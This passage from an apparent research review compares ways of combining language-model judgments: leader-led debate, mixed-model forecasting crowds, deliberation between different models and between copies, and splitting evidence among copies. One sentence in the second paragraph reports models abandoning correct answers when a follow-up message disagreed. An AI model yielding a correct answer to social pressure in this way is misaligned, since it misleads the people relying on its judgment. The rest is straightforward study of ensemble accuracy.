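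Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, reply with a design that gives the agents unequal roles. They draw on Hu and colleagues' theory that debate helps if at least one participant starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative. In their system, a leader answers alone and stops if the token probabilities in its answer show enough confidence. Otherwise it consults one peer at a time, first for an adversarial check and then for support, and revises its answer after each. Because only the leader receives messages, its belief generally doesn't equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, so the martingale proof no longer applies. Yoa and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of multi-agent systems while using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent.

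Breaking the symmetry allows a gain but doesn't guarantee one, since a leader could also drift toward wrong answers. The paper's proof of improvement assumes it doesn't. If the leader is uncertain on a share u of questions, its peers supply a good response on a share s of those, and seeing one raises accuracy by d, then overall accuracy rises by at least u × s × d. With u = 0.3, s = 0.5 and d = 0.2, that is 3 percentage points. But the proof also requires that the leader lose no accuracy on average when its peers have no good response. That is doubtful, given how often the models in *Challenging the Evaluator* abandoned correct answers when a follow-up message disagreed.

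### Crowds of different models

Using different models is a more direct way to get different errors. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Discord would announce plans to go public before July. They used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained further on forecasting questions. All five models received the same research on each question and made three forecasts.

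The researchers averaged every team of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. They scored the teams on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. The best team had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. The best team without Grok scored about 1.7 points lower, although Grok was only third in accuracy on its own. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

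An identity for squared error explains why a middling forecaster can be worth including:

error of the average = average error of the members − spread of the members around their average.

If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 and it happens, their squared errors average 0.085. The combined forecast of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.0625, which is that average minus the spread (variance) of the two forecasts, 0.0225. Grok's forecasts were nearly as accurate as the others and further from them, so including Grok increased the spread while raising the average error only slightly.

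These gains are small, and Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They also used the same 113 questions to choose the best team and to score it, which favors whichever team was lucky. The best team of five never relies on one model, partly because no model could supply more than three forecasts.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested a larger crowd of 15 models from eight companies, ranging from Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6. The models gave probabilities for 254 questions from the prediction market Manifold, without web search. On the first 208 questions, the models had an average Brier score of 0.342, and their averaged forecast scored 0.266. Dividing the first score by the second gives an effective number of about 1.3, which corresponds to a rough estimate of about 0.76 for r, the average error correlation.

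This estimate may overstate how similar the models' judgments are. If an event has a true probability of 50%, even perfect forecasters all miss by the same amount, and the calculation counts that as a shared mistake, along with any bias common to all the models. But it still shows how little a plain average of 15 models gained over a typical member. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work for the claim that models from different companies make correlated errors "at rates above 60%". That figure can't go into the formula for the effective number, because a rate of shared errors is not a correlation coefficient.

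Douven's main analysis covers the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, so no model could have learned the outcomes in training. On these questions, the averaged forecast scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. He then trained two programs to combine the 15 forecasts, using older questions. A logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, scored 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264.

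Douven concludes that the programs exploited differences in the models' errors. The regression did tend to give larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less correlated with the rest (rank correlation 0.48), and not to the more accurate ones (−0.08). But with only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 falls just short of statistical significance. Much of the improvement in Brier score may also have come simply from the programs pulling overconfident forecasts back toward 50%. One formula he derived from the neural network uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku 4.5's forecasts. It can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%, and its Brier score was 0.243.

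Moderation can't explain all of the regression's advantage, because the regression also ranked true statements above false ones in 63% of comparisons, whereas the plain average was at chance. Different models therefore seem to hold some complementary information that a simple average may fail to extract.

### Discussion between models and between copies

Schneider and Schramm (2025) report in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* that discussion improves forecasts in groups of different models but not in groups of copies. The groups of three contained either one each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro or three copies of the same model. Each member forecast 202 Metaculus questions alone, then read all three forecasts with their reasoning and forecast again. The members either all received the same background information or each received a different part of it. Xu, Tang and colleagues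 (2026) repeat the finding in their survey of forecasting systems, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*.

The table shows the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
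| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Discussion improved the forecasts of different models by about 4%, but the improvement was significant only with shared information and would not remain significant after correcting for four tests. With shared information, the changes for different models and for copies differed by 0.040 (rough 95% interval 0.01 to 0.07), so discussion probably does affect the two groups differently. With divided information, the difference could easily be due to chance.

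Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies have correlated errors and so offer one another no outside view. That fits the martingale argument, but as Xu and colleagues point out, the experiment didn't measure how much the models' errors differed. Mixing models may also have helped before any discussion, since the mixed groups' first forecasts were better than the copies' by 0.024 with shared information and 0.042 with divided information.

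Dividing the information among the panel members did not clearly make discussion more useful. This is a weak test of whether giving members different evidence helps, because the information itself didn't measurably improve the forecasts.

### Giving each copy different evidence

Li and colleagues' system, InfoDelphi, gives each copy of a model some evidence that the others lack. It uses three copies of GPT-5.4-mini and up to 30 documents for each of 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All three copies receive the half of the documents that best match the question, and the system divides the rest among them. The copies forecast, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. The system then averages the forecasts, giving more weight to those further from 50%.

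InfoDelphi was right on 77.9% of questions and had a Brier score of 0.178, which was 12% to 18% better than those of the strongest single-agent and multi-agent alternatives. Li and colleagues report that most of the gain from discussion disappeared when all the copies received the same evidence, because they herded toward a shared forecast. In one example, copies with identical documents settled on a wrong forecast with a Brier score of 0.45, while copies with different documents corrected one another and scored 0.004.

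The paper also derives how shared evidence affects error correlation. If a is the weight of the shared evidence in each copy's error, and V and W are the variances of the errors caused by shared and private evidence, then

r = a²V / [a²V + (1 − a)²W].

When a is 0.5 and the variances are equal, r is 0.5 and three copies count as 1.5 judges. When all the evidence is shared, r is 1. The formula is optimistic because it includes only errors that come from the documents. It gives an r of zero for copies that share no documents, although the same model may misread different documents in the same way. Adding a term for the model's own tendencies would keep r above zero however the system distributed the evidence.

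When copies have different information, their rationales can pass on evidence, which they can't do when ten copies defend the same verdict from the same facts. A copy that cites a document the others haven't seen gives them good reason to change their forecasts. If one copy knew only about the survey of 400 commuters and another had data from a comparison city, their discussion of the bus lanes could improve both verdicts. If both had only the survey, a skeptical persona could point out that data from a comparison city was missing but couldn't supply it.

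### What each kind of panel varies

The options differ in which source of error they change.

| What varies | Errors it can reduce | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Random differences between runs | Votes of five copies beat one copy in seven sets of questions |
| Persona | Mistakes tied to one way of asking | No gain in the median forecast over neutral reruns for simulated economists |
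| Devil's-advocate role | Overlooked objections, if the judge can tell good ones from bad | Part of the leader's adversarial check, along with other changes |
| Evidence | Mistakes due to missing facts | Clear gain for copies of GPT-5.4-mini |
| Model | Mistakes particular to one model | Small gains from averaging and discussion |
| Training | Habits acquired in training | The fine-tuned model took two of five places in the best team |

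The result for training is hard to interpret because Aitchison and colleagues didn't include the original GPT-OSS-120B. The fine-tuned version may have been useful because of the extra training or because the original already differed from the other models. The table also can't rank the effects of the options, since no row compares all of them on the same questions. The case for varying evidence or models rather than personas is partly theoretical. New evidence and different training can change what a judge knows, while a persona changes neither the facts nor the model.

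A tester can check whether a varied panel judges better on a particular task by using past questions with known answers. For each question, the tester collects ten neutral runs, ten runs with different personas and ten runs from different models, then compares the squared error of the three averages. If the persona average is no more accurate than the neutral average, varying the persona has not helped.

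### Mapping an unstable opinion

A panel can also be useful without producing a better verdict. One proposal, called "opinion fuzzing", is to ask many models the same question, using many wordings and simulated perspectives, and to study how the answers vary as well as their average. Suppose a city asks five models about the bus lanes in four wordings, five times each. If most of the variation is between runs, a few more runs will settle the average. If it is between wordings, the question may be ambiguous or close to the model's threshold. If it is between models, the city should find out what they disagree about.

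The prompts must leave the verdict to the model, which rules out "Argue against this claim". Wide disagreement among the copies is a reason not to rely on any single answer, but close agreement may only mean that the copies share a mistake, since one model gives a limited range of opinions.

### Objections without a vote

A skeptical prompt is also useful for finding objections for a person to weigh, whatever the value of r. A list of objections helps if it contains a valid one that the reader had missed, even if the model's verdict stays at "supported". If one objection is that the bus-lane survey had no comparison city, an official can look for commute times in a similar city without new lanes. Those data might change the verdict, and they would be a better reason to change it than the word "skeptical" in a prompt.

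A model told to find faults will usually list some even for a sound claim, so the number of objections is not evidence against the claim. To find out whether a skeptical prompt is worth using, a tester can mix its lists with lists from a plain request for weaknesses and have readers who don't know which prompt produced each list mark the objections that are valid and new to them. The skeptical prompt has helped if its lists contain more of these. Invalid objections count against the prompt, since someone has to spend time checking them.
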